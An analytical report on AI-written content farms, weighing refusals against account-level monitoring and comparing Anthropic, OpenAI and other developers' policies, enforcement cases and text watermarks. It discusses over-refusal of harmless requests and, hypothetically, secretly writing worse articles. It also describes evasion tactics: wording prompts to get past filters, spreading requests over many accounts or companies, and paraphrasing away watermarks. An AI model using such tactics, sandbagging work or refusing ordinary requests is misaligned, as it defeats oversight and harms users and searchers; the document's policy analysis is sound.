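The losses of wrongly demoted sites matter most on views that disregard harms as small as ten wasted seconds. Suppose 300 operators publish so much spam that Google adopts a stricter filter, which mistakenly demotes 30 honest sites and costs each owner $20,000 a year. Together the owners lose $600,000 a year, or $2,000 per spam operator. Google made the mistakes and should correct them, but it wouldn't have needed such a strict filter without the spam. Each owner has lost a livelihood, so a limited aggregationist can't dismiss their claims as too small. But a limited aggregationist would still find it hard to blame any one operator, because Google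 would have adopted the same filter to deal with the other 299.

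## Harmless writing requests that add up to a content farm

Google's filters act on published pages. An AI company could stop the same pages earlier by training its model to refuse to write them or by closing the publisher's account. This is difficult because most of a content farm's articles look harmless on their own.

Someone who asks an AI assistant for an article on how to boil eggs might run a food blog or be practising English, and nobody would object to the request. But a program could send 10,000 similar requests through one automated account, one for each phrase on a keyword list, such as "how long to boil duck eggs". At two cents an article, the batch would cost $200. Each request would be as harmless as the first, but together they would produce a site about as big as those in the 18-site network described earlier, which includes a site about eggs.

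### What each level shows

| Level | What it contains | What it could reveal about the egg articles |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | Topic, length and style | Nothing unusual |
| Conversation | Earlier messages and any standing instructions | A keyword list, or a request for forty near-identical versions |
| Account | Number, timing and similarity of requests | 10,000 articles from one template |
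| All users | Patterns shared by several accounts | Accounts that have split one job between them |

The model usually sees only a single message or conversation. If the publisher's program starts a new conversation for each article, the model gets 10,000 requests with no visible connection, but the company that runs the model can compare them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. One reason it gives for Claude to follow the company's more specific guidelines is that Anthropic can detect patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal.

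*Clio* (2024), a blog post, quotes a report by the newsletter Platformer about a group of accounts used to ask Claude for search-optimisation text. The prompts were carefully worded, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters. Anthropic found the group by using Clio, an internal tool for detecting coordinated misuse and unfamiliar threats, to compare accounts. Anthropic uses such tools alongside classifiers, which are programs that check individual requests and replies.

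Even the company sees only part of what publishers do. A publisher can split the work between two AI companies, neither of which sees the other's half, or download a model and run it without an account.

### What refusing would cost ordinary writers

Suppose in one month 20,000 people each ask for two how-to articles for ordinary reasons, and one content farm asks for 10,000. The farm sends a fifth of the 50,000 requests but is only one of 20,001 customers. A model that refused all such requests would turn away 40,000 ordinary ones to stop the farm's 10,000.

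The model could instead guess from the wording which requests come from the farm. If it recognises 60% of the farm's requests and wrongly suspects 5% of the others, it refuses 6,000 farm articles and 2,000 ordinary requests. Up to 2,000 people would then be denied help with things as harmless as boiling an egg. The farm's program, however, can reword a refused request and send it again. If every attempt has the same 40% chance of success, fewer than 800 of the farm's articles remain unwritten after five attempts.

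Whether blanket refusal would do more good than harm depends on how many visits the farm gets. If each refusal wastes one minute of an ordinary writer's time, 40,000 refusals waste 667 hours. With the earlier figures for a typical new page and ten wasted seconds a visit, the farm's 10,000 pages would waste only about 116 hours a year. If they drew as many visits as Causal's articles, they would waste nearly 37,000 hours a year. An assistant can't tell from the request which figure is closer.

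Reviewing accounts works better in either case. If the company reviewed every account that requested more than 500 articles a month, it would find the farm and none of the 20,000 ordinary writers. It would also find some honest bulk users, such as an online shop with thousands of products to describe, or researchers generating test pages as He and Govindan did. But having a reviewer contact a few unusual customers is much easier than having a model question everyone who wants an article.

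### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to reply as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looking for the best reply to all of them. In its example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably give it. Some tasks are too dangerous even if only one user in a million would misuse them, while others are acceptable even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

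The egg article is clearly acceptable on this test. But imagining different users obscures how many requests a content farm sends as a single customer. In the example above, 1,000 customers chosen at random would probably not include the farm, while 1,000 messages chosen at random would include about 200 of its requests. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. That works best when people rarely request such pieces for innocent reasons, but requests for articles about eggs are nearly always innocent.

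Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It asks Claude to take care when helping people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". That phrase fairly describes a content farm whose pages are worse than those they displace. Claude should give more weight to harms that affect many people, and less to harms that are unlikely or mild, or that would happen without its help.

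Anthropic also warns that refusing is never automatically safe, and that Claude shouldn't assume bad intentions without good reason. Claude can rely on other safeguards and needn't act as if it were the final one. Anthropic deliberately avoids committing Claude to one ethical theory, so these instructions don't settle whether ten seconds lost by each of many people should be added up.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leaves less to the model's own judgment. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users, in that order. The model should refuse only when this chain requires it. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first raising ethical objections. The model would presumably treat a request for a content farm plan the same way.

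OpenAI handles some misuse by acting against accounts. For example, a model may tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, although a thief could use the answer. OpenAI treats the thief's use as misuse by a person, not misbehaviour by the model, and may penalise that person's account. In a closer parallel to content farming, a model may write a persuasive speech for a broad audience, but OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale.

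The Model Spec mentions scale in other places too. OpenAI commits not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation, though this hardly describes a dull article about eggs. The Spec also warns models not to avoid topics in ways that, if repeated at scale, could exclude some viewpoints from public life. When a model acts on a user's behalf, it should prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users, which could matter if the model also publishes the 10,000 pages it writes. But OpenAI also tells its models not to take actions to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to, so a model shouldn't try to protect shared online information on its own initiative.

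These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes they describe concern topics such as conversations with teenagers and false premises in questions, not bulk writing.

### How an assistant could respond

An assistant asked for a single article about eggs should write it. It can also make the article more accurate and less padded, which helps searchers no matter who sent the request, so it doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. If better writing turns a ten-second loss per visit into a five-second gain, the same 10,000 pages help their readers.

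An AI assistant writing an article about boiling eggs has no first-hand experience to add to what other pages already offer. A better article may also rank higher and take more visits from the people whose work it repeats, and the publisher can still ask for padding. Secretly writing a worse article would be dishonest, and Anthropic tells Claude either to do its best or to be open about what it isn't doing.

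Asking everyone about their purpose would achieve little. If answering takes 15 seconds, writers would spend 167 hours answering for the 40,000 ordinary requests in the example. Someone running a content farm can reply that the article is "for my blog", which may be true. If a program sends the requests, there may be nobody to reply, and the assistant's question could end up on the published page. Anthropic points out that people who give false reasons take on part of the responsibility for any harm, but that doesn't help a searcher who opens the page. A question is more useful when someone wants forty versions of the same article, because a person comparing drafts will answer differently from a person filling forty sites.

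Some requests reveal a manipulative purpose, such as a request for 500 rewrites of a competitor's article that differ just enough for Google not to recognise them as copies. Few honest people would ask for that. If 95 out of 100 such requests come from spammers, refusing them all turns away five honest users, who can explain what they need. Publishers will learn to leave out the purpose, as the accounts in Platformer's report apparently did. But then they have to send the rewrites as separate, ordinary-looking requests, which creates the pattern that account-level checks are designed to detect. Refusing open manipulation can therefore make monitoring more effective even when publishers evade the refusal.

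Requests for fake experience are harder to judge. A publisher might want an article in which an invented cook claims to have tested 200 eggs. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts itself, so they don't forbid writing this for someone else. Claude would still have to consider whether readers are likely to be deceived and harmed, because a false claim to have tested wild mushrooms could get someone killed, even if one about eggs may do little damage.

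If the company leaves all detection to account-level monitoring, the assistant can help ordinary writers without suspicion. The company then has to be willing to lose paying customers, give honest bulk users a way to appeal, and analyse people's conversations, which some users will dislike. The most sensible approach is for the assistant to answer individual requests well and refuse openly manipulative jobs, while the company monitors accounts for the rest.

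### Loyalty to the user and costs to everyone else

The best argument for loyalty to the user is that the user knows far more about the article than the assistant does, including why they want it and whether they will check it before publishing. An assistant that second-guesses them will often be wrong, and its mistakes will do the most harm to people who have few alternatives, such as non-native speakers and small firms. If a company with hundreds of millions of users decided which articles deserved to exist, it would be setting editorial policy for much of the web. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can use and help shape, which is hard to reconcile with that kind of control. The publisher still decides whether to publish the article, and Google can still demote it.

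People who want the assistant to consider small, widespread harms can accept most of this for one article. They object that the assistant works for the user, while the searchers who will open the page have no say. An AI company also can't easily argue that one more page makes no difference, because its policy covers all 10,000 pages and every other farm it serves. A searcher might lose five hours a year to such pages. If one company's model had written half of them, the company would have contributed to two and a half of those hours, which a limited aggregationist may take seriously. But the interests on the other side grow too, because a policy that affects all those pages may also affect everyone who uses the model to write.

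The two sides should therefore agree about the single egg article, but they disagree about what an assistant should do when it learns from the conversation that the article is one of thousands. The argument for loyalty is most convincing when the assistant knows little, and it weakens as evidence of a harmful bulk job accumulates.

### "They can just use another model"

Refusing a request may prevent nothing, because the user can switch to another company's model. This is a strong objection to refusing single requests, since switching is easier for the farm than for ordinary writers. The farm changes one setting for all 10,000 articles, while thousands of individual writers each have to find another tool.

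The objection that other companies would accept the work anyway is weaker against refusing openly manipulative jobs. If every company accepts them for that reason, they all become easy to carry out, when a shared refusal might have made them expensive. Some publishers who are refused will also end up with a model that costs more or writes worse, and they may be easier to catch because detectors recognise some models' text much better than others'.

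Anthropic treats a user's ability to get the same help from another source as a reason to worry less about helping, but not always a decisive one. Claude should hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find them elsewhere. Articles about eggs are much less dangerous, so it should matter more that other models could write them.

### What models have agreed to write

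Spammers have easily gotten text from at least one major company's models. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* describes AkiraBot, a program that posted advertisements for a fraudulent search-ranking service in websites' comment sections and chat windows. According to the security firm SentinelOne, it generated messages with OpenAI's technology, targeted 420,000 web domains and successfully spammed 80,000. A single message promising a small business more visitors can look like ordinary marketing, but it becomes spam when a program posts it on thousands of sites.

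The Naver experiment and the test sites of He and Govindan, both described earlier, show that models accept at least some mass-writing jobs, but neither team set out to measure how often models refuse.

To measure that, researchers could send each model the same job in several forms: a single article, forty articles in one conversation, a batch with a stated plan to fill a network of sites, and a batch with a stated plan to deceive Google. They should also include honest bulk jobs, such as a charity's translations, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score.

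### When every user has a separate assistant

Assistants that each serve their own user can produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something they shared, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order. It compared giving each person a separate AI agent with having a single agent serve everyone.

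In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's specific request about twice as often as the teams.

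Like the agents in these experiments, a content farm's assistant works for one person while the results affect many. But everyone in the experiments had an agent acting for them, and searchers have none when a publisher orders articles. The agents also did badly mostly because they failed to act or coordinate, whereas a content farm's assistant harms searchers when it succeeds at its job. *Worse Together* therefore supports the general point that serving each user separately can be bad for the group, but it can't show how much harm mass-produced pages do.

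*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a different problem that may be closer to what happens in search. People and AI agents chose between roads after the same traffic warning. The agents tended to react alike and had longer journeys. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged under an hour, and none of the agents did. Publishers who ask the same model which subjects to cover could get similar suggestions and compete for the same queries. This depends on what they ask, since copies of one model in the study spread out fairly evenly after a different message.

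Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to help separate agents do better. In the clinic, patients with urgent problems needed appointments when the calendar was already full. Giving every agent the same clear booking instructions raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. This gives some support to putting outsiders' interests into shared guidance instead of expecting each assistant to work them out alone. However, the clinic's agents could follow an agreed rule that urgent patients come first, while publishers and searchers have no agreed rule about which pages should exist.

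## AI developers' rules on spam and mass-produced content

An AI company needs a rule that lets it close a content farm's account. Developers have many rules against fraud and deception, and several developers ban spam. But most pages on a content farm are neither false nor fraudulent, and it is unclear whether any of these rules covers them.

### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without defining any of these terms. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, also bans fake reviews, groups of websites that hide a common source, and misleading material planted where search engines or AI systems will draw on it.

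Google last changed its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* in December 2024. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same wording in September 2026. Meta attaches a policy to its downloadable Llama 4 models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

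| Developer | Date | Rules closest to content farming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Spam, deceit, impersonation |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Spam, fake reviews, invented authors, disguised networks of sites, planted sources |
| Google | December 2024 | Spam, deceptive actions, false claims that only a human wrote something |
| Mistral | September 2026 (date recorded) | Deliberately misleading content, fraud, impersonation |
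| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | Spam, fake reviews, passing off output as human-written |
| DeepSeek (V3.2) | December 2025 | None in the licence |

Whether AI developers' spam rules cover mass-produced articles depends on what "spam" means. Google's search policy counts mass-produced pages as spam if they exist mainly to manipulate rankings. But Search Engine Journal reports that Google's policy for AI tools lists spam as a security violation, alongside phishing and malware, which suggests it means unwanted messages rather than web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which meaning they intend. Causal's 1,800 articles break both companies' rules if spam includes mass-produced pages, but probably break neither's if it only means unwanted messages.

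### How the rules have changed

OpenAI used to pay closer attention to bulk writing. According to the changelog at the end of its policies, it clarified in February 2021 that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, and it simplified its guidelines on copywriting and article writing in January 2022. At that time developers also had to get OpenAI's approval for their applications. OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped the requirement to register applications on 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. It now relies on finding violations after they happen, and has little alternative with hundreds of millions of users. It no longer has a published rule specifically about articles.

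Anthropic has moved in a similar direction more recently. Its previous policy, from September 2025, treated automatically generated content published for outside readers as a high-risk use, and required publishers to have a person review the content and to disclose the use of AI. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the new policy leaves this category out. The old category was about news and media, so it might never have covered a site about boiling eggs. Still, it came closer than any current rule to addressing the problem with content farms, which is that nobody checks the pages.

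Anthropic has also narrowed its rule on hiding AI authorship. In 2023, it forbade users to "impersonate a human by presenting results as human-generated", and ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* shows the clause still in force in April 2026. The current policy instead forbids fake personas that mislead people about where content came from. A publisher who puts their own name on an AI-written article may have broken the old rule but probably doesn't break the new one.

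Rules against deception have become more specific over the same period. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company combined restrictions from several sections into one that covers both political and commercial campaigns. Anthropic says it already prohibited this activity, so headlines about a new ban overstate the change. However, the company may now act when it suspects a violation, while the old text referred to violations it had learned of. That could help with bulk accounts, where the pattern of requests is suspicious but no single article proves a violation.

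Google's wording has changed too. Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features* quotes an earlier version that forbade presenting generated content as "original works" in order to deceive. The clause now covers only claims that a human alone created the content. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and didn't affect enforcement.

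### Which content farms break the rules

The 18-site network that He and Govindan traced would probably break Anthropic's current rules. Its invented authors seem to count as fake personas that mislead readers about who wrote the articles. If the owner presents the sites as independent to hide their common source, that breaks another rule. A company that sets up several supposedly independent review sites to recommend its own product would break the rule on planted sources.

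The rules are harder to apply to Causal, which published under its own name on its own site and whose errors were apparently accidental. Anthropic's ban on plagiarism would cover close rewrites of another site's text, but Causal seems to have copied only Exceljet's list of topics. A plumber who adds 200 unremarkable AI-written articles to a business site breaks no rule unless those articles count as spam.

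Another of Anthropic's rules might fill part of the gap. It forbids using Claude to get around the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Someone who uses Claude to write for several Amazon accounts in order to exceed the limit on new titles would presumably break this rule, as would someone who earns money from AI-written posts on Medium. It is less clear whether the rule covers publishers who break Google's spam policy, because a site can appear in Google's results without its owner agreeing to any terms.

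Anthropic prohibits spreading false or misleading medical, health or science information, so a mushroom guide with dangerous errors could break its rules even if nobody intended to deceive. But it requires a qualified person to review health advice only when the advice concerns a particular individual, and it exempts general educational material. An unchecked article about a medicine is therefore acceptable unless it is wrong.

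A developer could close the gap by requiring anyone who automatically publishes large numbers of articles to have a person check each one. If a check takes two minutes and the checker earns $20 an hour, it adds about 67 cents to the cost of a two-cent article. At $2 per thousand views, the publisher then needs about 340 views to break even instead of ten. Many content farms would become unprofitable, while a charity that already pays people to check its translations would be unaffected. But the developer can't see whether anyone checked the articles, so honest publishers would bear most of the cost unless the developer also inspected some of the published pages.

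### What happened to accounts that broke them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented case resembling a content farm, a political operation in which a French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake local news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Its software requested each article in a fixed format, with three or four links to other pages on the site to help it rank in search engines. At two cents each, those 8,913 articles would have cost less than $180 to write.

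The operation's sites revealed their connection in September 2025 by publishing nearly identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators link them to one account. Anthropic banned the agency. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible interest from readers.

An agency that published egg recipes in the same way would leave similar traces. But Anthropic found this agency while investigating influence operations in the region, and it isn't clear that anyone at the company looks as hard for mass-produced recipes.

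Bulk users can avoid detection by spreading requests across accounts. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines. If the egg publisher in the earlier example split 10,000 articles among 29 accounts, each would request about 345, below the review threshold of 500. Companies therefore have to look for links between accounts as well as count requests. They can also share information, which makes it harder for a banned customer to move to another company. In Kenya, someone used the same template to order posts in batches of 50, some praising a politician and others advertising shops. Anthropic found that account after a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender.

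Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often it closes ordinary spam accounts. Its totals for banned accounts don't show this either, because they cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. An earlier edition of that page, from Anthropic (2026), gives 1.45 million for the previous six months, and Anthropic (2025) gives 690,000 for the six months before that. The nearly eightfold increase in the first half of 2026 could mean more abuse, more users or better detection.

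People appealed against 398,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, just over a tenth. The reversals were under 0.4% of all bans, but the true error rate could be higher because most people who lose a free account probably don't appeal.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's moderation methods, which include classifiers, reasoning models, user reports, and human reviewers. It isn't clear how much web spam these methods catch. In the AkiraBot case described earlier, an outside security firm exposed the spammer's use of OpenAI's models.

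### Models that anyone can download

Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, without an account the company could close. The company also can't recall copies people have already made. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids spam, but Meta can't see what people generate with their own copies. To enforce the rule, it would first have to find the spam elsewhere and prove which model wrote it. DeepSeek has no such rule for V3.2.

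Content farms don't need the best models to write short how-to articles, so a farm that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can easily switch to an open-weight model. Rules for hosted models still raise its costs a little, because it then has to manage its own hardware or rent it. Companies that rent out hardware could also set limits, and they can see how much text a customer generates even if they choose not to read it.

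### Labels and watermarks

If developers can't stop mass-produced text, they might at least mark it. Metadata, which is information attached to a file, works fairly well for images but poorly for text, because it disappears when someone copies the words into a web page. Developers can also use a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the model's vocabulary in half, then makes the model more likely to choose a word from one half. The split changes with each word, so readers don't notice the pattern.

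Someone with the key can then count the words from the favoured halves. Ordinary text should contain about 50%. If *g* of the *n* words are favoured, the watermark's strength is:

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

A 400-word article with 240 favoured words has a *z* of 4, which only about three in 100,000 human articles would reach by chance. If the publisher has another model reword the article and the count falls to 206, *z* drops to 0.6, which more than a quarter of human articles would reach. The watermark is also harder to detect in text that leaves little choice of words, such as a table of boiling times. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually switch the watermark off.

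The EU and China nevertheless require marking. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This rule has applied to new systems since August 2026, and older ones got a few extra months. Publishers must also tell readers about AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The egg site probably doesn't have to tell its readers that its text is AI-generated.

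China's rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. Providers must add hidden labels to the metadata of generated files and, for many services, visible labels too. Users who post generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for labels. A user can ask for text without the visible label but then becomes responsible for adding one. The rules give platforms more information for identifying generated content, although a publisher willing to break them can still delete the label.

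Reliable marks would help search engines notice when a site suddenly starts publishing thousands of generated pages, and would let researchers measure how much generated content people see without relying on detectors. But they wouldn't show whether a page is any good. As with Kagi's rule against AI-generated sites, demoting every marked page would hurt honest publishers, while dishonest ones would remove the mark.

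### Why developers might not try very hard

A developer that bans bulk customers loses revenue to a competitor. The sums are probably small. If content farms bought a billion articles a year at two cents each, developers would earn $20 million in total. A stricter rule could cost developers much more if it drove away honest bulk customers.

Developers also have reasons to want a clean web, because they train models on it and their assistants search it for answers. Anthropic's rule against planted sources protects both people who search the web and Claude's own answers. But like Hardin's herders, a developer that sells mass-produced articles keeps all the income and shares the damage to the web with every other developer.

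Google has the most complicated position because it sells AI models and places advertisements through AdSense on many sites that consist mostly of AI-generated content, but also runs the search engine whose results those sites can spoil. It probably stands to lose more from bad search results than it could gain from selling articles at two cents each. It could also check whether its own models wrote the pages it demotes by comparing those pages with the models' past output, though many customers would object to that use of their data.

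### What developers could publish

Developers could define spam with examples and say whether 1,000 accurate but redundant articles count. They could also report how many accounts they closed for bulk web content, how much those accounts had generated, and how long detection took. Detection time matters because a content farm that loses its account after publishing 50,000 articles has already done most of what it set out to do. Developers should break down appeals the same way, because a strict rule is most likely to hurt honest bulk users. Anthropic already files content moderation reports for some features of Claude under the EU's Digital Services Act, and could include these figures there.

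To estimate how many content farms a developer misses, independent researchers could open accounts and request articles the way the farms do, without publishing them. This would be a better test than counting closed accounts, which leaves out the farms the developer missed. If the researchers set up 100 imitation farms and the developer caught 30, the true detection rate would probably lie between 21% and 39%. They would also need 100 accounts that generate content in bulk for honest purposes, to see how many the developer closed by mistake. The researchers would need permission, because OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing".
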